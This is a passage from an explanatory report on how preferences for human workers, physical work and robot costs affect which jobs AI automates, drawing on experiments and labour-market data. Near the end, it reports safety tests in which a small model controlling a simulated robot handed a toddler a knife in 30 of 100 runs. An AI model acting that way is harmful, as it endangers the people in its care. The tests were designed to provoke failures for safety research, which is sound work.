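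That last preference protects little more work than a rule that requires only a signature. Some objections that sound like a wish for a person are really about quality. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which patients resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. Such patients might accept a system that clearly took those details into account.

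### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which people's choices affected what they earned. In July 2026, 296 Americans each designed three computer games with an AI coding agent. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a ball and a paddle, and gave the agent three rounds of instructions to improve it. In August, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators did the same.

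The AI's games came from a language model that wrote one set of instructions for the same coding agent. The model could not test or revise the games, so the people had an advantage.

The buyers were the 296 amateur designers and, later, 549 other people. Each buyer stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer then drew a random price. If it was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid that price and played the game. Buyers did best by stating their true maximum, because with a lower figure they could miss a game at a price they would accept, and with a higher one they could overpay.

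The amateur designers were willing to pay 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for one another's. The later buyers also valued the AI's games above the professionals', and rated the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished.

So far this is a result about skill. To measure a preference for people, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game and kept it from others. The preference is then

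(human price − AI price, when buyers know) − (human price − AI price, when they don't)

Across all buyers, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the humans' games when buyers didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The preference for a human designer was therefore 0.8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later remembered them correctly for 93% of the games. They also didn't pay more for a human's game when they knew that the designer would receive the money.

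The published p-value of 0.79 implies that the estimate has a margin of error of about six cents either way, so a moderate preference for human designers could have gone undetected. But buyers who knew which games the AI had designed still paid more for them, so any such preference was too weak to offset the difference in quality.

The human designers had also used AI to write the code, so buyers chose between games made by AI alone and games made by a person working with AI. Every game involved some AI. This could matter a great deal, because some evidence from art suggests that buyers react strongly to even a little AI. The experiment is most relevant to designers who direct AI tools, as many people in creative jobs may soon do. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to ordinary creative jobs but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

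The designers misjudged the market. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. SHRM's client-preference figures may contain the same kind of error, because they come from workers describing what their clients want.

### Labels on art, stories and comforting messages

Other experiments keep the product the same and change only the label, which often matters for art. McGurk and Khachaturov describe auctions by Mandel and Imas in which people bid much less for artwork if they believed AI had been even slightly involved. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also reports that people judged art with an AI label to show less skill and be worth less money. The effect was much weaker when participants didn't have to compare human and AI work directly, and most shoppers don't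 make that comparison.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, telling some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. Readers who thought AI had written it rated it lower, but the study found no difference in how long people spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish the story. A painting may differ from a story because its owner displays it and its history is part of what the owner has bought.

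The closest evidence on care comes from a study of comforting messages. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared AI and human replies to people who had described a difficult situation. AI's replies made recipients feel more heard than replies from untrained humans did, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI.

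*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to people. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a machine can show that it has understood a problem, but its sympathy means little if it may feel nothing. Participants also valued a reply less when they suspected that a person had used AI to write it.

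These results best support the idea of a social role, because only the supposed author of the words changed. They agree with the high repugnance score for therapists. But the participants gave ratings and didn't pay, and the short-story experiment shows that a lower rating need not mean a lower price. A message from a stranger is also very different from months of therapy.

### Job interviews by an AI voice

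In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied applicants for real jobs at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a choice between the two.

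Interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes and all followed the same guide. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide. Applicants also took a standard language and reasoning test.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
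| Were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The AI did well at interviewing, a task that takes social skill. It covered an average of 6.8 of the firm's topics, compared with 5.5 for recruiters. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although they found the AI less natural. Most of the firm's recruiters (61%) had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

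Among applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI interviewer. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. People's general opinions of AI were a weak guide to their choice. Even among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer.

Several things besides a preference for machines could explain the 78%. The AI was available immediately, while a recruiter had to find a slot. If applicants didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and offered the choice, which may have nudged some towards the AI. Applicants who picked the AI also had lower test scores, so some may have thought it would be easier to impress. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes applicants as choosing strategically between two methods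 of assessment.

The experiment also distinguishes preferring a person from insisting on one. When applicants could have a human recruiter without giving anything up, 22% of those who made a choice picked the recruiter. When the firm offered only the AI, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, though others may have avoided the call altogether. Most applicants who would have preferred a recruiter apparently accepted the AI, perhaps because they needed the job.

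Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, though he doesn't seem to have wanted the result. He told Poets&Quants that the 78% figure "saddens me most as a human being" (*AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*). The study's setting is a more serious limitation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Applicants for senior posts have more power to insist on meeting someone, and they use the interview to judge the employer too.

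Fewer applicants went through with an AI interview in *Better Together* (2025), where recruiters invited 4,323 people to one lasting 30 to 40 minutes and 1,108 completed it. The study had no human interview for comparison, so the length may have put people off more than the AI did.

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, people still made the hiring decisions, and applicants knew this. The experiment therefore shows only that most applicants didn't need a person to ask the interview questions. They might have minded more if a machine had also rejected them.

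### Klarna's return to human staff

Commentators often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as proof that customers want to deal with people. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

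Klarna kept using the assistant. Later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change of course. Siemiatkowski's main complaint was about poor quality, which better software could fix. The case is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference for dealing with a person, but it does suggest the company saw commercial value in offering customers one.

A company needs far fewer staff to offer a person to anyone who asks than to give one to everybody. Suppose 100 agents used to answer all of its calls, and 22% of customers now ask for a human, as in the job interviews. It needs about 22 agents, or somewhat more if those customers have harder problems. If only the 5% who refuse to deal with AI get a person, it needs five. In both cases, the company can truthfully advertise that customers can always talk to a human.

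### Long relationships, and who pays for them

The encounters in these experiments were short, with games lasting about a minute and interviews less than half an hour. A child spends years with the same carers, and a therapist's client may return every week. Over that time, people could come to value a particular carer in a way they wouldn't value a call centre agent, so the experiments probably underestimate how much people prefer a human in care, teaching and therapy.

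But a long relationship could also favour a machine like Restrepo's tireless AI therapist, and some people do get attached to companion chatbots. No experiment described here followed the same clients for months with both a human and an equally good AI, so whether long relationships favour the human or the machine is a guess.

In many of these services, the person who wants a human doesn't pay the bill. Suppose a therapy session costs $120 with a person and $10 with an AI that gets equally good results. If an insurer covers both in full, except for a $20 fee to see the therapist, clients will choose the therapist whenever they value human contact at more than $20. If the insurer instead contributes only $10 to any session, they will choose the therapist only if they value human contact at more than $110. Many therapists will then lose clients whose preferences haven't changed.

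Governments face the same choice in schools and care homes, although voters can punish them for it. The Friis and Riley survey may be most useful here, since it records what people would object to as citizens. Employers have the most freedom. The applicants in the Philippines weren't customers of the recruitment firm, so the firm could use the AI whether they liked it or not.

A business may want a person to do a job even when the people it contacts would rather not deal with one. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers were less effective than humans at collecting debts. Hardly anyone in debt wants a call from a collector, but lenders have a reason to keep human callers if debtors feel more bound by a promise to a person than by one to a machine. Surveys of customers would miss this kind of demand for human workers.

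Even a strong preference for human workers doesn't guarantee them good pay. Occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more, according to the abstract of *Performance or Principle*, but childcare has the second-highest repugnance score and is poorly paid. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that the women, migrants and people on low incomes who do much of the care work may not receive the extra money that clients would pay for a human.

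### What prices could settle

The deciding evidence would be the price people pay for human service when they know an equally good AI is available. Existing markets rarely provide this evidence, because the human and the machine usually differ in quality and customers often don't know which one they are dealing with.

Auctions come close to testing whether people will pay more for objects made by a person. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment that auctions artworks and mugs printed with poems, and tells only some of the bidders whether a human or an AI made them. Researchers could run a similar test for services that people use by text or phone, such as tutoring. They would first have to confirm that pupils learn as much from the AI as from a human tutor, then tell families which tutor is the AI and let them spend their own money over a school year. For childcare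 or nursing, where nobody could mistake a robot for a person, researchers would have to compare the prices of human and robot care once both were available.

A preference for a person protects a job only if customers will also pay the extra cost. Suppose a human tutor charges $30 an hour and an equally good AI costs $2. A family that would pay $5 an hour more for the human will still choose the AI unless the tutor lowers the rate to $7. At $30, the tutor keeps only the families who would pay at least $28 more, so the number of tutoring jobs at that rate depends on how many such families there are and how many hours they buy.

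## How far does physical work limit automation?

A family can choose between a human carer and a robot only if a robot can provide the care. Software can already tutor a child or answer a bank's phone calls, so customers can choose between a person and a machine for those services. They mostly have no such choice in nursing, plumbing and roofing, and nearly every study of jobs' exposure to AI makes these jobs look safe.

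Brookings' *AI Built Environment Careers Methods* (2026) notes that studies of AI exposure agree in placing physical, manual and craft occupations at the low end. But these studies rate what language models can do, and Sartor, Seamans and Thompson point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) that such measures largely leave out physical tasks by design.

Sartor's team illustrate this with results from Mertens and colleagues, who tested language models on O*NET tasks. A language model first picked out the tasks where AI might save at least a tenth of the time. Workers with relevant experience then judged whether the AI's output was good enough to use without edits. After both steps, the models could do 12% of tasks in construction and extraction and 52% in computer and mathematical occupations. Almost all of that gap arose in the first step, because builders have little paperwork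 for AI to speed up. Among the tasks that passed the first step, workers accepted between 50% and 69% of the output in every group of occupations, so AI isn't especially bad at the paperwork builders do have.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a pattern now called *Moravec's paradox*. Machines do well at much of what people find hard, such as mathematics or the board game Go, but badly at things most people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup.

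*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) gives four possible reasons why physical work is hard to automate. Movement and touch evolved over a far longer time than mathematical ability, so nearly everyone is good at them, while mathematical ability varies widely. Developers have much less data on physical work than on writing or programming. Much physical skill is *tacit*, meaning that people who have it can't fully explain it. And the brain may have circuits for seeing and moving that work better than today's artificial neural networks.

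Schaal had language models score about 19,000 tasks on these four points. Management and science scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. Schaal overstates the result by arguing that the scores describe how automatable work is in general, regardless of what AI can do now. The long evolution of physical skills explains why robots lag behind, but it doesn't prevent engineers from catching up, and companies can collect the missing data. The scores also correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so they may partly reflect what AI could already do.

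Many of the practical difficulties in automating physical work come from touch and variety. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots for the research group Epoch AI, describes how a flexible cable twists and sags while a robot tries to plug it in. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. For example, a robot that has learned to open one lock may be unable to open another.

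The difficulty of adapting to new situations and handling objects helps explain which physical jobs robots entered first. Self-driving cars such as Waymo's face widely varied situations, but they avoid objects rather than handle them. Robots also deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote equipment. For most work that involves handling or assembling objects, robots are still being tested in the laboratory.

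Employers can sometimes make physical work predictable enough for existing robots. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest warehouse with robots. A builder can't make a muddy site predictable, but can have wall panels made in a factory, where robots work well. A burst pipe, however, has to be repaired where it is. Physical work is therefore safest from automation when nobody can move it or redesign the place where it happens.

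### Matching robot capabilities to jobs

Sartor and colleagues built an index for *physical AI*, meaning robots that run on general learned models rather than fixed programs. The index uses the same principle as the Felten measure behind the IMF's figures.

The researchers first used a language model to list 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. These include grasping, using tools, moving over ground, planning a route and physically assisting a person. A second model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 human abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, and the researchers averaged each pair's ratings and divided by four to get a score from 0 to 1.

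An ability's score is the sum of its 16 ratings. Spatial orientation has the highest, 11.75. Manual dexterity scores 7.00, speaking 1.54 and writing 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its abilities, with more weight on those that matter most in the job and that it needs at a high level:

exposure = sum of (ability score × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

Suppose a job used only manual dexterity and speaking, with weights (importance × level) of 0.3 and 0.4. Its exposure would be (7.00 × 0.3 + 1.54 × 0.4) ÷ 0.7 = 3.88. If the weight on dexterity doubled to 0.6, the exposure would rise to 4.82.

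The researchers then rescaled the results for 774 occupations so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For some groups of occupations, the table compares these scores with scores on the Felten measure for language models, which uses the same kind of scale.

| Occupations | Exposure to robotics | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
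| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transport and moving materials | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

The rankings of occupations by exposure to robotics and by exposure to language models are almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.93 across 22 groups. Robotics exposure averages 0.23 in the lowest-paid 5% of occupations and −0.65 in the highest-paid 5%, while exposure to language models tends to rise with pay. An office clerk who retrains as a builder therefore becomes less exposed to language models but more exposed to robotics.

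These scores are an upper bound. The rating instructions were to assume that the robot already had the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. So hand sewers rank third of the 774 occupations, even though robots struggle with soft materials. Airline pilots rank fourteenth, even though the law requires two of them on every scheduled flight.

The index also treats the capabilities as separate, but a plumber has to crawl, look, feel and turn a wrench within the same minute. When seven people rated 50 of the pairs as a check, they broadly agreed with the model on the order but not on how high the scores should be. The index can therefore rank jobs, but it can't be used to estimate what share of work could be automated.

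### Counting what robots have already done

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff rated whether any robot demonstrated so far could do each physical task in O*NET. They concluded that robots can do about three-quarters of US physical work, which takes up 34% of all working hours.

In *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a South Korean news report on the study, 최 (2026) explains how that figure was calculated. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of them, which amounts to 34% of all working time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found a similar share of physical work, 51%, but counted all of it as work AI can't do, whereas Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated that some robot can do most physical work.

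"Some robot" covers robots that can work in very different settings. The researchers separated tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from tasks they can do in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and tasks they can do in unpredictable places, such as roads. Most of the 34% depends on robots that work only in limited settings. For example, bolt-tightening can count as feasible because a robot can do it on an assembly line, even though most people who tighten bolts work somewhere else.

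Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed in both studies, but the results differ for repair, which scores well above average in the index by Sartor and colleagues. Anthropic found that present-day robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled places. Both results can be right, because repair draws on grasping, tool use and a sense of space, which robots may one day combine but haven't yet. For someone repairing boilers now, the Anthropic study is the better guide to the next few years, but the index by Sartor and colleagues suggests that the work could be automated later in their career.

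The Anthropic study also estimates the pace of past progress: in a typical year, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots came within their reach. At that rate, halving the remaining quarter would take about 34 years. But most of that record predates robots that run on general learned models, so it may be a poor guide to future progress.

Together, robots and language models could do tasks that fill about 80% of working time. The researchers describe the remaining 20% as either highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack. They do not claim that the 80% will be automated.

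### From one success to a full shift

A task counts in the Anthropic study once a robot has demonstrated it, but an employer needs a robot that can do the task all day. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims that they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The number of workers such a robot replaces depends on how often someone has to help it.

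Suppose a robot handled one part every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeded 96% of the time, it would fail about 38 times. Fixing those failures at two minutes each would take a person about 77 minutes, so one person could look after six robots. At a 99% success rate, one person could look after 25. Robots that fail too often to run unattended can still eliminate many jobs, provided they work about as fast as a person and their failures don't stop the line.

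Small failure rates matter more when a job has many steps. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot managed each one 96% of the time, it would complete 44% of repairs without a mistake. Robots that detect and correct their own mistakes would complete more repairs.

Rivière and Denain reviewed the best results they could find in February 2026. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Stage |
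|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Similar or faster | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% over one hour | Four times slower | Shown in the laboratory |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | Five times slower | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Opening a lock with a key | About 52% across a set of similar challenges | Five times slower | Serious limits in the laboratory |
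| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Fragments only; a person drove the screws | – | Early research |

The evidence in the first row comes closest to a working day. It rests partly on interviews with roboticists, who put the reliability of these warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. The robots do one simple kind of task in a building laid out for them. The package-sorting result comes from a single hour of uncut video, longer than most demonstrations but only an eighth of a shift.

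Physical work is harder to automate in homes because they keep changing. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, but no robot had cooked a dish such as pasta from start to finish.

### Chatbots that control robots

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, which could get around the shortage of robot data. How well the models do this depends heavily on whether they have to direct every movement themselves.

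In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), Anthropic researchers had several models direct a simulated arm in a kitchen, one movement at a time. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. None could get a collapsed humanoid to its feet. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move.

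The models did much better when they gave instructions to a separate program already trained to move the robot, although that program usually did even better without their supervision. Five months later, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the general-purpose model Astra had beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

Two trials with a robot dog show which part of the work has become easy. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its staff, none experienced with robots, into two teams and asked them to make the dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use the company's model Claude, while the other had only the internet. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked almost alone, with a researcher plugging in the laptop and approving its commands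 (*Project Fetch*, 2026).

In three runs, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. But these tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the dog's camera and writing a program to recognise the ball.

The model then failed at fetching. It could send the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't correct the dog's movements well enough to bring the ball back. People could do this with a hand controller after some practice, but neither team managed to write a program for it. A colleague with more robotics experience later wrote one, and Ilie and colleagues think the same model probably could too with more time. The experiment covered only three runs of about 15 minutes, much less than a working day,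 but its result fits Moravec's observation that physical skills that come easily to people are hard for machines.

### What an hour of robot work costs

To replace a worker, a robot must be able to do the work and cost less than the worker does. *Beyond AI exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) was an early attempt to estimate whether automation would be cheaper, using computer vision. According to Sartor and colleagues' summary, it found that only a minority of the vision tasks exposed to AI would have been worth automating at the costs of the time. The study covered only vision software, whereas a robot also needs hardware that has to be bought, installed and maintained.

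The gap for robots is much wider. The Anthropic study estimates that robots can do 34% of tasks, but only 0.3% at a cost that competes with people. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete, and 최 reports that they can do 97% of its tasks. Robots have welded cars for decades, but they can't compete on cost for a welder's whole job, which also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the quality of the work. A machine that does all of that costs about five times as much as the person.

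A robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, costs between $300,000 and $500,000. They note that a robot can work about 20 hours a day. The table is based on an assumed life of five years.

| Use | Hours in five years | Cost per hour at $300,000 | Cost per hour at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
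| 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | 10,000 | $30 | $50 |
| 20 hours a day, 300 days a year | 30,000 | $10 | $16.67 |

If the robot unloads boxes as fast as a person, as Stretch appears to, the cheaper machine pays for itself in a busy warehouse when a worker costs the employer more than $10 an hour. In a small warehouse with one shift, the threshold is $30. These figures leave out electricity, repairs, installation and the employee who brings Stretch to the right container, so the actual break-even labor costs are higher.

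*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives an even wider range in its title. Hours of use could explain part of that range, and speed could explain more. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that costs $10 an hour but works at a quarter of a person's speed costs $40 for each hour of human work it replaces. Slowness matters less in a home, where the laundry can take all afternoon.

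Idle time is a particular problem for robots in the trades. A plumber's robot would spend much of the day in a van, and each visit might require a different skill. Large employers with one repetitive task have the strongest reason to buy robots. Amazon has more than a million in its warehouses, but most have little autonomy. Robots that make their own decisions are still a small fraction of industrial robots.

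### How quickly the cost could fall

If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic expects it to take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of tasks. A 20% drop in price, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the share only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

If the price falls by 3% a year, it drops by about 70% in 40 years. The same drop would take less than 12 years at 10% a year, and between five and six years at 20%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the past trend continues.

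Sartor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that cost will keep limiting the automation of physical work. Besides buying the machine, companies must spend time and money fitting it into their workplace, and they need skilled staff to program it. A robot that could learn a new task without specialist programming would reduce these other costs, even if the hardware stayed expensive. This has yet to be achieved, and the companies attempting the hardest tasks still train their robots on data from each task.

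Predictions of cheap household robots also have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Robots have improved since then, but the price of one that can cope with an ordinary home still has to fall a long way. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could reliably clean and fold laundry would have a large market at about $20,000.

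### Physical jobs with all three requirements

Many highly exposed physical jobs have little protection from automation besides the need for physical work. Customers don't care who packs their parcels, and packing doesn't require a licensed person, so an employer is free to buy a robot if it can pack more cheaply. Construction is only partly different, since some trades require a licence but few owners mind whether a person or a machine laid the bricks.

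Nursing requires physical work, personal contact and accountability. A nurse who gives a frightened patient an injection has to find the vein and hold the arm steady, reassure the patient, and answer for giving the right drug and dose. The Anthropic study found that robots can do little of nurses' work even in highly controlled places. The work of surgeons, midwives and paramedics is similar. Childcare workers handle small children all day, and Americans objected to automating their work more than almost any other job. Hairdressing has the same three requirements in milder form. Hairdressers use scissors close to customers' faces, nearly all of them need a licence, and many customers enjoy the conversation.

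The IMF's physical component includes working close to other people, which matters here mainly because a robot's mistake can injure someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when a situation was described in words, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situation. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these aren't the rates to expect in a real nursery, but they show that a model's safe answers in a chat are weak evidence that it would control a robot safely.

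Such failures also make the three protections partly dependent on one another. Hospitals, regulators and parents have good reason to insist on a person while robots are clumsy and sometimes dangerous. If robots became as safe and gentle as a good nurse, the work would no longer physically require a person, and much of the case for legally requiring one would disappear too. Only patients who prefer a human even when a robot is just as capable would be unaffected.

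Until robots can do a job's physical tasks, the need for physical work protects more jobs than the need for a person's signature. One lawyer can sign for work that ten used to do, but a nurse can turn only one patient at a time, so more patients need more nurses. Robots could reduce the number of nurses needed per patient well before they can replace a nurse. If turning a heavy patient takes two nurses and a lifting robot can do the work of one, the hospital still needs a nurse at every bedside but only half as many nurses for lifting.

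## Do jobs with stronger human requirements fare better?

To find out whether human requirements make a difference, researchers have to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much they need a person. If nursing grows while clerical work shrinks, the reason could be patients' wish for a person or nurses' legal duties, but it could also be that AI can do much less of a nurse's work than a clerk's.

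### What a fair comparison needs

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares, for example, customer service representatives with interior designers. AI can do parts of both jobs, but designers do less structured work and have to visit sites more often.

Even comparing a well-matched pair of jobs isn't enough, because jobs with strong human requirements may be growing faster for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, an ageing population needs more carers. Making the same comparison among jobs with little exposure to AI gives an idea of how large the difference in growth would have been without AI. The table illustrates this with invented changes in employment.

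| | Weak human requirements | Strong human requirements |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | −12% | −4% |
| Low exposure | +3% | +5% |

Among the highly exposed jobs, those with strong requirements did 8 percentage points better. Among the others they did 2 points better, so the protection is worth

(−4 − (−12)) − (5 − 3) = 6 percentage points

This calculation assumes that nothing else affected the four groups differently, which is hard to ensure for the years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. US interest rates had been rising since March of that year, and employers were advertising an unusually large number of jobs after the pandemic. Hiring would probably have slowed even without AI, and more in some industries than in others.

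Researchers should also use scores for human requirements from before the study period, because AI may change those requirements. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) tracks O*NET's ratings of abilities, skills and knowledge from 2011 to 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of human capabilities, but more proficiency in the capabilities most exposed to AI. Ratings from 2026 therefore partly reflect AI's effects on job requirements.

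### Fewer postings in one study, more unemployment in another

SHRM divided 755 occupations into four groups by their share of jobs at high risk, meaning jobs that are at least half automated and have no nontechnical barrier. Between November 2022 and April 2026, the 12-month average of job postings, based on data from the company Lightcast, fell by about 25% in the two lower-risk groups and by close to 40% or more in the two higher-risk groups.

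OpenAI's figures seem to contradict this. Richmond used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to calculate unemployment for the four groups in OpenAI's framework.

| Group | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
| Will reorganise | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| May grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
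| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Both results can be right. An employer can stop advertising for clerks without dismissing any, and the people it would have hired may find other work or stay in education. Richmond groups unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't appear in any group. SHRM's figures also start earlier than OpenAI's, near the peak of the post-pandemic boom, so they include the loss of postings in 2023, which happened too early to count in OpenAI's.

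The groups also differ in pay and turnover. Roofers, for example, probably move in and out of work more often than accountants. When unemployment is steady,

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. Suppose f is 30% for everyone, while s is 1% in office jobs and 1.5% on building sites. Unemployment is then 3.2% in the offices and 4.8% on the sites. If hiring slows everywhere and f drops to 26%, the rates rise to 3.7% and 5.5%. The same slowdown adds 0.5 points in one place and 0.7 in the other, without AI playing any part.

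SHRM's result is weak evidence about human requirements, because its risk measure combines automation with barriers. Most of the occupations with the lowest risk rank there because little of their work is automated, not because they have unusually many barriers. Differences in automation could therefore explain the entire gap in postings. SHRM also warns that the riskiest occupations cluster in a few industries, which may have had other troubles.

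The three fields where workers most often reported a barrier also have the largest shares of high-risk jobs, so postings probably fell a long way in many occupations with plenty of reported barriers. This is some evidence against the idea that barriers protect jobs. SHRM could test the idea properly with data it already has, by comparing highly automated occupations with many barriers to those with few. The 2025 answers would be better for this, since workers gave the 2026 answers after most of the period was over.

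In OpenAI's table, the higher-risk and reorganised groups differ mainly in whether the work needs a person, yet unemployment rose by 0.3 points in both. The equal rises don't suggest that needing a person protects jobs, but they are only weak evidence against the idea. The higher-risk jobs are also more exposed to AI, and a household survey can't reliably detect differences of a few tenths of a point between groups like these.

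### Results that concern only exposure

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory used the same household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among those with none. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would have picked up a recession that doubled office workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a slow decline.

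Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people looking for a first job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%, while the share starting jobs in highly exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. Relative to unexposed jobs, young people's entry into exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release was on average 14% lower than in 2022. That result is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such fall. Some of the young people may have kept their old jobs or gone back to university instead.

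Exposed jobs did better in a comparison covering a longer period. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared occupations using scores that rate how well Microsoft's Copilot assistant can help with their work. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4.05% in 38 occupations with the highest scores and fell by 1.3% in 35 with the lowest. Many of the low-scoring jobs are physical, and the pandemic hit them hard, so this period is a poor test of whether physical work protects jobs from AI.

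Broady and colleagues also grouped 70 of these occupations by Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of automation. On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and grew by 8% in the low-risk ones. This grouping reflects human requirements more closely, since the probabilities depend on ratings of dexterity, persuasion and care for others. Prosthodontists, who make and fit replacement teeth, are in the low-risk group, and their numbers grew by 55%.

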